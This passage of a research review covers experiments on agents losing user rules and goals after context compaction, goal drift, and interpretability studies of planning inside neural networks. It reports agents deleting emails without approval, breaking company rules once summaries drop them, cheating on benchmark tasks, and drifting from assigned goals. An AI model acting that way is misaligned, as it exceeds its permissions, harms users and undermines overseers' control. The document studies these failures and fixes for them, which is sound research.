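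Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their agent, which ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox and wait for the user's approval before deleting any. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it and sent a short message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but after compaction it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

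The rule was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the summary kept the rule. When the user repeated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. Other parts of the summary may have caused these deletions. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

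### What a summary of limited size can hold

Tirmazi and colleagues examine how much of this loss is unavoidable. They model a single compaction as a game against an opponent who represents whatever the agent will need to know later. In the Context Selection Game, the opponent chooses a set of items, such as error messages, decisions and instructions, and gives each a size. The compactor sees the items and keeps some with a total size of at most $B$. A question arrives only after this choice, and the score depends on how well the remaining items answer it.

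In the Context Generation Game, the compactor can write any message up to length $B$, and an interpreter answers the question from that message. For a coding agent, the message is the summary and the interpreter is the next call to the model.

The second game is equivalent to a standard problem in computer science called one-way communication. Alice has some data, and Bob has a question about it. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing his question. The one-way communication complexity $R^{\rightarrow}_{\epsilon}$ is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's expected error at or below $\epsilon$, whatever the data and the question. If Alice is the compactor and Bob the interpreter, the smallest sufficient summary has length

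$$B_{\min}(\epsilon) = R^{\rightarrow}_{\epsilon}(\Pi)$$

where $\Pi$ is the communication problem with the same data and questions. The proof is short, because a strategy in the game and a strategy for Alice and Bob consist of the same two functions. The benefit is that known results about messages now apply to summaries.

The two games can require very different numbers of bits. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items and the agent will later have to say which of them occurred. Naming one item takes 10 bits, so a compactor that keeps items whole needs 10,240 bits if all of them occurred. A written message needs only 1,024 bits, one yes or no for each possible item. For $n$ possible items, the totals are $n \log_2 n$ bits and $n$ bits.

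Even an ideal summary runs into trouble when nobody knows what the questions will be. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that records which outside software packages a program uses. Later, a user asks whether any of them are on a list of packages with security flaws. The list could consist of any single package, so the summary must make it possible to tell, for every package in existence, whether the program uses it. If the program uses $N$ packages out of $U$ possible ones, this takes at least

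$$\log_2\binom{U}{N} \ge N\log_2\frac{U}{N}$$

bits. For 1,000 packages out of about a billion possible names, the minimum is around 20,000 bits, and simply writing out all the names takes 30,000.

Accepting some errors is only of limited help. A Bloom filter is a compact table that shows whether an item belongs to a set, with occasional false alarms. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would need only about 9,600 bits for the 1,000 packages. But if the user's list had 1,000 packages that the program does not use, the filter would almost certainly report at least one of them as used.

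These bounds apply to large collections of details. A single rule like "ask before deleting anything" takes only a few tokens, so almost any summary has room for it. If a summary omits the rule, that is because of how the model wrote it, and better compaction could prevent the omission. The theory also assumes that the later call has only the summary, so it does not cover an agent that can reread its files.

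Real summaries can be far worse than the theoretical optimum. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a context with 15,000 items and told it that they would later ask only whether a given item was in it. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses and much worse than those of a Bloom filter of the same size. Their theorem covers only one compaction. They note that each further compaction can only discard more, but how fast the errors grow is an open problem.

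### What survives repeated summaries

Zahn and Chana measured this growth for 20 decisions about a software project, each mentioned once at scattered points in a simulated conversation of 88 turns. All of the decisions departed from common practice, such as retrying a failed request 7 times instead of the usual 3, or not using Redis, a popular data store, because the client had vetoed it. A model then summarised the conversation, more work followed, a model summarised the summary, and so on. On average, 91% of the decisions survived one compaction, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. With the full conversation, the model recalled all 20.

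After the decisions disappeared, the model went back to common practice and showed no sign of doubt. In another test, the model had to answer direct questions about drug measurements from a summary. It answered 40% correctly and said it lacked the information for the rest. A missing rule is harder to notice than a missing measurement because nobody asks the model about the rule.

The three compactions shortened the text 31-fold, which would reduce the original 23,000 characters to about 740, or 37 per decision even if the summary contained nothing else. Commercial scaffolds usually leave much more room, so 46% is probably too pessimistic for them. Zahn and Chana were also arguing for a memory store they had designed, which kept all 20 decisions.

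Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on more realistic work. Their agents used the open-source scaffold OpenCode to replicate machine learning papers, rebuild command-line programs from scratch and train small language models. The researchers varied the context length that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, OpenAI's models went through an average of 15 to 28 compactions per run. At the highest, OpenAI's models and Claude Opus 4.6 went through one or two.

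The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on the papers at the lowest setting, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The researchers tested only a few tasks from each benchmark, and the results for training small models varied too much to support a conclusion.

The summaries preserved the task's rules less reliably than its scores. When the agents rebuilt programs, the prompt told them not to copy the original, not to use the internet and to write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the agents were explicitly asked to include constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The missing rules do not explain why some agents cheated, because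 the cheating began before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. They identified 269 instructions and checked whether the next summary kept them. The overall loss was 19%, or 24.5% when a model from a different company judged the summaries, but it depended heavily on the kind of instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
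|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. If the summary omits a feature, the agent can often work out what it was building from the half-finished code. But it could not learn from the files that the user had asked it to leave another module alone. The study did not measure how often agents broke the missing instructions, so the harm to users could be larger or smaller than these percentages suggest.

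The losses were heavier in the main experiments of Wang and colleagues, who inserted 15 different rules into records of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries kept only 17% of the rules on average. Some of these records do not closely resemble a long job. The chat records, for instance, were made by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably treat an early rule as obsolete. Another test avoided this problem by using 126 rules that people had written in real software problem reports, and the full records of agents that solved those problems. None of the methods kept more than 28.6% of these rules.

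Rules survived more often when they came near the end of the record, when the user called them important, and when the record was short. In one setting, about 90% survived when the record was only 10,000 tokens long. Rules about how to work survived least often, much as in the real coding sessions.

### Taking a rule out and putting it back

Showing that an agent's behaviour depends on a rule in its text requires changing the rule and nothing else. Chen did this in *Governance Decay* (2026), with nine tasks and seven models. Each session began with a rule, such as never sending email outside the company. After some routine work, the user asked for something that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call, for example by comparing the recipient's address with the permitted domain. No model broke the rule while it was in the context, but after one compaction the models broke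 it in 30% of sessions.

Three other models judged whether each of 81 summaries still contained the rule, and Chen took their majority vote. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 cases where the summary contained it, but broke it in 40% of the 63 cases where the summary did not. A more direct test gave GLM-5.1, an open model, a summary that left out the rule, then the same summary with the rule added. The model broke the rule 60% of the time with the first summary and never with the second. This is similar to activation patching, except that the experimenter changes a sentence instead of an activation.

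Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke a company rule, in 15 sessions per combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM seemed to follow the rules closely when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke them about half the time when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that it matters which model writes the summary but not which model acts on it. That conclusion is too strong, because DeepSeek broke the rules almost three times as often as Claude when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. A model's weights evidently influence what it does when the rule is missing.

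Comparing the results by type of rule shows the role of the weights more clearly. Five of the nine tasks had arbitrary company rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emails in languages other than English. In these tasks, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points. The other four had safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. In those tasks, the rate rose by only 6 points, and in two of them it did not rise at all.

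This is fairly direct evidence of what the text and the weights each contribute. Without the sentence, the agent often ignores a company rule but mostly keeps to a norm it learned in training. The reversion to common practice that Zahn and Chana observed fits the same pattern. However, each of Chen's tasks ends with a single decision to refuse or comply, which a trained reflex could produce. To find out whether the weights hold a goal, researchers would have to see the model work towards a result over several steps without any prompting.

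### How compaction can help an agent reach its goal

Long histories can also hinder an agent, and removing old material can help it finish. VG and PS (2026) of Bud Ecosystem, a company that sells software for running agents, tested its compaction system in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights and a context window of about 49,000 tokens attempted each of 100 software repair tasks twice with compaction and twice without. Compaction raised the success rate from 41% to 53% in the runs long enough for it to matter, a difference that is only just statistically significant ($p = 0.043$). It made practically no difference in short runs.

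Compaction helped mainly by giving the model more room to reason. Without it, 102 of 200 sessions ended because the model's reasoning in a single turn used up the rest of the context window, compared with 85 with compaction. On one task, the agent failed after 46 turns without compaction but succeeded after 177 turns with five compactions, so its goal must have survived all five well enough for it to finish. The benefit disappeared when sessions were limited to 45 minutes, because the median summary took 161 seconds. The developer was also testing its own product, and success on the repairs does not show whether the agent kept following other instructions.

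An agent may do better if it chooses when to compact. A fixed limit can interrupt a calculation or discard a fact that the agent has just checked. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold regularly asks the model whether this is a good moment, and gives it a short list of criteria. The model should compact when it has finished a part of the task, and wait when it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. If $x$ is the original prompt, $y$ the work so far and $\tilde y$ the summary, then compaction changes the model's input as follows:

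$$(x,\, y) \;\longrightarrow\; (x,\, \tilde y)$$

On competition mathematics, the method raised accuracy by up to 18.1 percentage points over a single attempt without compaction. Much of this gain came from using more tokens, since compaction at fixed intervals with about as many tokens scored only 7.4 points lower in the same case. On search tasks, the method beat agents without compaction by 5 to 9 points and cost 30% to 70% less per question. These agents are unlikely to lose their assigned goal because, as the formula shows, the scaffold always keeps $x$ and lets the model summarise only its own work.

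The same approach can protect rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting rule into a separate list, which the scaffold attached to every summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules. In a test where the model chose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it, it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%. Chen had the scaffold put the original rule back after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero.

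Storing a copy is not enough. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and mentioned the file in the summary, but scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Putting a rule back into the model's input works without any decision by the model, whereas a file helps only if the model opens it and finds the right passage. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores may have a similar cause.

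### Drift while the goal is still in the text

Agents can drift from a goal even when compaction has not removed it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated stock market. The instructions gave each agent one goal, such as maximising profit, while the environment presented a conflicting one, reducing emissions. Agents drifted further when messages pushed them towards the other goal and when they had spent longer on an intermediate task. Instructing the agent in its prompt to pursue only its assigned goal reduced the drift considerably, though the amount varied between models.

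*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent models mostly resist the direct pressure. But when researchers gave them a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, many continued in the same direction instead of returning to the assigned goal. A model's general tendency to prioritize its main instructions over later ones poorly predicted how well it resisted.

In this setting, the instructions still stated the goal, but the model's past actions served a different one. A model that continues text has reason to treat past actions as evidence of what comes next. If it has been buying shares in clean companies for 50 turns, another such purchase fits the record better than a sudden return to pursuing profit. On the view that the model writes a character, it may infer from the record that this character cares about emissions. Either way, a series of actions can introduce a goal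 that the text never states.

This makes goals in the text useful, because users can easily change them, but also fragile, because a summary, a misleading message or a history from another agent can do the same. *Inherited Goal Drift* also mentions a risk in reducing drift, since an agent's inability to hold on to a goal over a long context currently limits how much harm it can do through deception or manipulation. Models that resist drift better will be more reliable when their goals are good, but also harder to redirect when their goals are bad.

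### Removing every trace of a goal

If an agent still pursues its goal after a compaction, this shows very little about whether its weights hold the goal, because the summary may contain it or the agent may have reread it in a note. In both cases the loop holds the goal, since it lasted only through a copy outside the network. To test whether the weights hold it too, an experimenter would have to remove these copies and see whether the agent still pursues the goal.

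A goal that the user assigned during the session is lost once every trace of it is removed from the text the model receives. The weights stay fixed, so the probabilities of the model's next actions depend only on that text. A copy of the model that had never been given the goal would assign the same probabilities if it received the same text. So if the agent still pursues the goal, either some trace remains in the text or the weights already favoured that goal before the session began.

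Traces of a goal are hard to remove. In the calendar repair, if an experimenter deleted the programmer's request from the summary and then deleted the note about the billing module, the agent might still run the tests, see that one fails and repair the code. It would have got the task from the failing test, and its weights would have supplied at most a general tendency to make tests pass. File names, unfinished code and messages from other agents can also reveal a goal, and the stock market experiments suggest that a record of past actions can be enough. With Codex, an outside experimenter cannot read everything that compaction keeps, because part of the result is encrypted.

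A better experiment would give the model a new task in which nothing suggests the goal. Suppose an agent kept the tests passing in one project, and the experimenter suspects that its weights contain a lasting aim to do so. The same model could be given a writing task in a folder that also contains a program with a failing test. If the model repaired the program without being asked, and found another way when its first approach was blocked, the aim would likely come from the weights. If it ignored the failing test, the aim in the first project probably came from the text in its context. One such result would not be conclusive, since a model might have a goal that only certain situations bring out.

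If the agent instead drops its goal as soon as the text is gone, the network may still have agent structure. A chess program can read its aim, to win or to lose, from a settings file. Deleting the file would remove the aim but leave the program's representation of the board and its search through possible moves. A language model could similarly take its goal from the prompt and plan how to reach it with machinery in its weights. Compaction experiments can show where the goal is stored, but finding the planning machinery requires looking inside the network.

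## Evidence of planning and search inside networks

Studies of neural networks use the word "planning" both for representing a future outcome and for comparing ways to reach one, so it helps to distinguish four abilities: representing a future step or word, holding several options, evaluating them, and choosing among them by an objective. Someone who compares the prices of several trains to Rome and books the cheapest uses all four, while a commuter who boards the same train every morning has a destination but compares nothing. An internal optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, needs all four because it searches through options for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly.

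The clearest evidence comes from networks that solve puzzles and play board games, where researchers know what a good plan looks like and can check whether the activations contain it.

### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

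Most of this research examines the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that Guez and others designed in 2019. Its memory consists of channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. Before each move the network runs its three layers three times, and unlike a transformer it carries its memory over to the next move. It learns by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning its developers give it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step.

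Such networks behave as if they plan. If a network is shown the opening position ten times before its first move, its solve rate rises by 4.7%, even though the repetition gives it no new information about the level. The network evidently uses the extra time to compute something, but that computation is not necessarily a search.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to look for the plan. For each square, a probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction, from only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. These probes predicted far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed something that the board does not show directly. The predictions for a whole board, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

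To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short one. They then changed its activations $g_{x,y}$ at chosen squares,

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the vector that the probe had learned for prediction $k$. On the short route they added the vector for "never", and at the start of the long route the vector for its direction. When the two routes were for the player's own walking, the network took the long one in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. When they were for pushing a box, it did so in 56% to 81%. Random vectors of similar length achieved 28% to 34% for walking and 4% to 32% for boxes. The routes in the activations therefore influence how the network plays the rest of the level.

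Bush and colleagues also looked for evidence that the network evaluates its routes. In some of their examples, a longer route replaced one blocked by an obstacle, or two boxes exchanged targets. When the network had to wait five steps before moving, the routes the probes decoded became steadily more accurate. These results suggest a search, but a process that gradually improves a single guess could also produce them.

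### How routes grow and disappear

Taufeeque and colleagues settled much of this by reading the network's weights. They found that its routes can be read directly from its channels, without a probe. If the "box right" channel has a high value at some square, a box that reaches that square will move right. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold routes for the boxes, the player or both. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%.

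A route begins at both ends, where the weights that take the board as input activate a few squares next to each box and each target. Other weights, arranged in small grids called kernels, then extend these pieces by computing each square's new value from the values around it. In the "right" channel, one kernel copies activity one square to the right, which extends a route forward from the box, and another copies it one square to the left, which extends a route backward from the target. Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn, usually when it cannot continue straight ahead. Together, the kernels contain part of a model of the game, since they encode where a box ends up after a push.

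The same kernels remove bad routes. Walls produce negative values in the route channels. When a route hits a wall, the kernels carry the negative value back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can grow from an earlier square. If two complete routes remain for one box, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the square where the routes part, and only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

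The experimenters tested the backtracking in a similar way. In one large level, a route growing back from the target hit a wall and faded, and the correct route replaced it. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the route did not fade, and the network planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this change in 512 levels. It kept the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85% of cases in the channels that hold distant plans, but in only 49% in the channels for the next few moves, possibly because negative values there also have other functions.

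A mechanism of this kind should work on boards of any size, but this one works only up to a certain size. The network was trained on boards 10 squares wide, and on much larger ones its routes fade before they meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 stopped the routes from fading, and the network then solved a level 40 squares wide that it had failed before. A lookup table would have no weights that could be strengthened to produce this improvement.

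Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic internal optimisers exist and that this network is one. The network holds several candidate routes, rejects those that hit obstacles and acts on the winner. It is less clear whether it has an explicit objective. Every step lowers the score, so a network that pursued the reward would compare the lengths of its routes. In one experiment, a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7, and the researchers wrote both routes into the network's memory with two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer route. It usually prefers short routes only because it extends each route one square at a time, so the short ones connect first.

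The network is a clear case of learned search but a borderline case of an explicit objective. The strength of a route works somewhat like a score, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the strongest route wins. But strength does not reflect a route's length, and the network prefers short routes because of the timing of its search. The part of the network that predicts future reward probably counts the squares on the planned routes, but according to Taufeeque and colleagues, that count does not decide which route wins. One can reverse a chess engine's scoring without changing its search, whereas reversing this network's preference for short routes would require changing the search itself.

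Some of the network's behaviour remains unexplained, including how it decides to leave one box for another, and why a slight change in an obstacle's shape or the player's position sometimes changes its route for no good reason. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks with the same design. That design gives every square its own place in memory, which suits a search that spreads across a grid. A transformer that reads text may learn something quite different.

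### Looking ahead in chess

A year earlier, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) had found part of a search in a transformer. The chess program Leela Chess Zero searches a tree of moves, using a network to suggest which moves to try. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the tree search. It has 15 layers, treats each of the 64 squares like a token, and chooses a move in one forward pass. Playing this way, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

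The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. In one example, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White mates with the rook. Giving up the knight makes sense only to a player who foresees the mate. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position with a different best move. They then ran the network on the original position and replaced its activations, one square at a time, with those from the altered position.

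In the tenth layer, copying the square where the piece lands on the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average. So the network stores something about its later move on the square where that move will end, and its choice of first move depends on that information.

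Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head in the twelfth layer often copies this information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting a single attention value in this head to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 values to zero had a much smaller effect. Finally, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

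The network was likely to look ahead in these puzzles, so the results do not show how often it does so in ordinary play. The results were also weaker in puzzles without a sacrifice like the knight's, and they concern a single line of play, whereas a search compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

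Looking ahead also does not guarantee that the result decides the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", and argues that the network's learned priors (its general preferences among moves) can override the look-ahead. An optimiser in the strict sense would choose the option that its search rates best, but in this network the search seems to be one of several influences on the move.

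Leela's developers train the network to predict the moves that the tree search will favour, so it is an amortised optimiser in Millidge's terms. But it also learned to work out later moves when given a position. Training a network to imitate the results of search can therefore put some search inside it, a possibility that Millidge's distinction left open.

### A rhyme before the line

Language models have no board on which to look for a plan, but a rhyming couplet can serve a similar purpose, because the end of the second line has to rhyme with the end of the first. Lindsey and others used one in 2025 to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with a line that ended in "like a starving rabbit". It could have written most of that line without an ending in mind and then looked for a rhyme, or it could have chosen "rabbit"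 first and written towards it.

To find out, Lindsey and others broke the model's activations down into features, using a second network trained to turn them into a long list of numbers, most of them zero on any given text. Ideally each number stands for one concept, such as rabbits. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and for "habit" were both active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead, and the words before the ending changed too.

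They also tried to make the model plan for a chosen word by injecting the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the line ended with the injected word. The model had originally continued a poem about moonlight with a peaceful night, but with "rabbit" injected, it wrote a line that led up to a lone white rabbit.

The intervention shows that the model represented a possible last word early and that this representation influenced the words leading up to it. Two candidates were active, so the model had more than one option. We don't know what decided between them. The model may have evaluated how well a rabbit suits a line about a carrot, or "rabbit" may have started with the stronger activation because "rabbit" and "carrot" often occur together. The injections show what the model can do with a planned word, but not how often it plans one without an injection.

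### The same couplet in a smaller model

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes equally well.

They count a feature as part of a plan if it meets two conditions. The feature has to promote a word the model will write later, and suppressing the feature early has to change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the planned word, and remove that word from the output. A feature that promotes the word but matters only just before it appears is a sign of improvisation. No features in Gemma's line met both conditions. Some features behind "habit" responded to its sound and others to words expressing compulsion, such as "had to grab", and their effects combined only at the last word.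 The search covered only the features that best explained each token, so it could have missed a weak plan.

Gemma did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of (subject, mark) pairs by mark. Python counts from zero, so the correct code uses the number 1 to refer to the second item in each pair. A feature that promotes "1" was active several tokens before that number. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket at once and left out the sorting rule, and the program failed its tests. In other tasks, and even at neighbouring tokens of the same program, the model improvised.

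The feature in this example may represent the task's requirement for the second item rather than a decision to write a particular token. Suppressing it would then have the same result, because the model would lose its representation of part of the question. Nainani and colleagues exclude cases where the planned token already appears in the prompt, but a prompt can imply a token without containing it.

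They also compared the model before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. On tasks that the tuned model solved by improvising, the untuned model was also consistently right. It did worse on tasks that involved planning, although it still showed signs of planning. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning refined an existing planning ability rather than creating it. Since they chose only tasks that the tuned model could solve, the comparison somewhat favours that model.

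### Planning and the size of the model

Planning may emerge as language models get larger. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this in Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. They distinguish forward planning, in which an internal representation causes a particular word to appear later, from backward planning, in which it also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. Predicting a model's later output with a probe is not enough to show either kind of planning, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many tokens ahead even though it doesn't need a plan.

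One of their tests needs only a single step of planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and accuracy rose with size among the models in between. In a related task, some of the smaller models worked out that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so their difficulty was not always in finding the answer.

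Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting them to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many mistakes, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. The effect was much weaker when the researchers kept all other features fixed, so the features for "accountant" act largely through other features that select the article, rather than by promoting "an" directly. The interventions had almost no effect for words that take "a", the more common article, so the model seems to use the plan mainly when its default would be wrong.

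Couplets gave a different result. The largest model found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but usually only in the last few words. Near the end of the second line, some features signaled that the line was about to end, and these directed attention back to the end of the first line. This carried the rhyme sound to the current position, and the model picked a word to match it.

Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyme sound at the end of the first line with another one. The models with 8 and 14 billion weights switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the new and the original lines and steered the model towards the new rhyme again. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after both sets of lines. It had therefore not worded the new lines to lead up to the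 new rhyme, whereas Claude had worded its line about the rabbit to fit the ending. The larger models showed occasional signs of planning over a few words, for phrases such as "in the night".

The models use different mechanisms for the article and the couplet, and Hanna and Ameisen describe their planning abilities as piecemeal. This fits the view of a language model as a store of shallow circuits fairly well, except that some of the circuits concern words the model has not yet written.

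### Readable plans and active ones

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the information probes can read from a model with the information the model uses, in 14 models from three families. Ma and Rui gave each model the first line of a couplet and trained probes to predict the rhyming word that would end the second line. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models and in every Gemma-3 model, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the new line. The difference tended to grow with model size. Taken alone, this would suggest that large models generally select a rhyme before they begin the second line.

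Ma and Rui got a different result with activation patching. They took pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at one position from the "fear" line into the "fright" line. If the model's next line then rhymed with "fear", the activations at that position had carried the rhyme. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they copied the activations from all layers at once.

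| Model | Copying at the last word of the first line | Copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Copying activations one layer at a time showed that the last word controlled the rhyme up to about layer 30, and the line break controlled it after that. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Copying only what these heads pass along changed the rhyme 57% of the time, close to the 63% that Ma and Rui achieved by replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer.

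In the other models, the rhyme was readable at the line break, but changing it there did not change the poem. These models could still get the rhyme from the last word of the first line, which Ma and Rui had left unchanged. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 completes its couplets the same way. Ma and Rui report that *What's the plan?* (2026), by Maar and others, reached a similar result by adding steering vectors to the activations. In that study, most open models with up to 30 billion weights kept the rhyme information at the last word of the first line.

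The experiment does not prove that the information at the line break is useless in these models, since the last word may serve as a backup. Even if the line break affects the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, the model may not have planned a word there. It may store only the sound that the next line has to end with, and choose the word when it reaches the end. Ma and Rui did not test whether the middle of the line prepares for its ending. Their patching results also rest on five pairs of first lines, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large to be due to the choice of sample.

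### Keeping alternatives

These studies follow a single word or rhyme, whereas someone who plans would also keep other possibilities in mind. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tested for this by measuring how much information different parts of a computation share. They trained a second network to compress many activations into one of a limited number of codes. For the code $Z_A$ of one group of activations and the code $Z_B$ of another, the shared information is

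$$I(Z_A;Z_B) = H(Z_A) + H(Z_B) - H(Z_A,Z_B), \qquad H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain a code's value is, and $H(Z_A,Z_B)$ is the entropy of the two codes together. If each code has two equally common values, they share 1 bit when one always determines the other and none when they are independent. If a model has prepared later parts of its answer, its activations before the answer should share information with those it produces much later.

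How far ahead this information reached depended on the task. It was concentrated on the next token in an artificial language where each token depends mainly on its neighbours, but reached further in tasks that require looking further ahead. It also reached slightly further in models trained to predict several tokens at once than in models trained to predict one.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that, in path-finding tasks with several correct answers, a model's activations held information about correct answers it did not give. For example, if two routes lead from A to D, one through B and one through C, and the model writes the route through B, its activations may also hold information about the route through C. The amount of information varied with the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model.

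This is weaker evidence that a model considers several options than the competing routes in Sokoban. A prompt that describes the map already contains both routes, so activations that only record the map would share information with either. The method measures averages over many prompts and changes nothing in the network, so it cannot show that the model compared the routes, or that it would have chosen the route through C if the route through B had been blocked.

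### Optimisation on the examples in a prompt

A different claim about internal optimisers does not involve future words at all. In 2023 von Oswald and others argued that transformers can run an optimisation algorithm on the examples in their prompt during an ordinary forward pass. Suppose a prompt lists pairs of numbers $x_i$ and $y_i$ and then gives a new $x$ without its partner. One way to predict the missing number is to find the slope $w$ that makes the squared error

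$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2$$

as small as possible. Gradient descent starts at $w = 0$ and repeatedly changes $w$ a little in the direction that reduces the error. After one step of size $\eta$, the prediction for the new $x$ is

$$w_1 x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i x)$$

A simplified attention head computes exactly this sum by multiplying the new $x$ by each earlier $x_i$ to get a weight, then adding up the $y_i$ with those weights. One layer can therefore perform one step of gradient descent, and a stack of layers can perform several. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, the slope starts at 0 and moves to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. Von Oswald and others reported that small transformers trained on such problems learned something close to this method.

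If so, training can produce a network that runs its own optimisation algorithm. Taufeeque and colleagues object that reducing the error of a linear fit is not agentic behaviour. It adjusts a prediction to data, while an agent chooses actions for their effects. Jenner and colleagues point out that this kind of research uses problems that one simple algorithm can solve, and models trained for the purpose.

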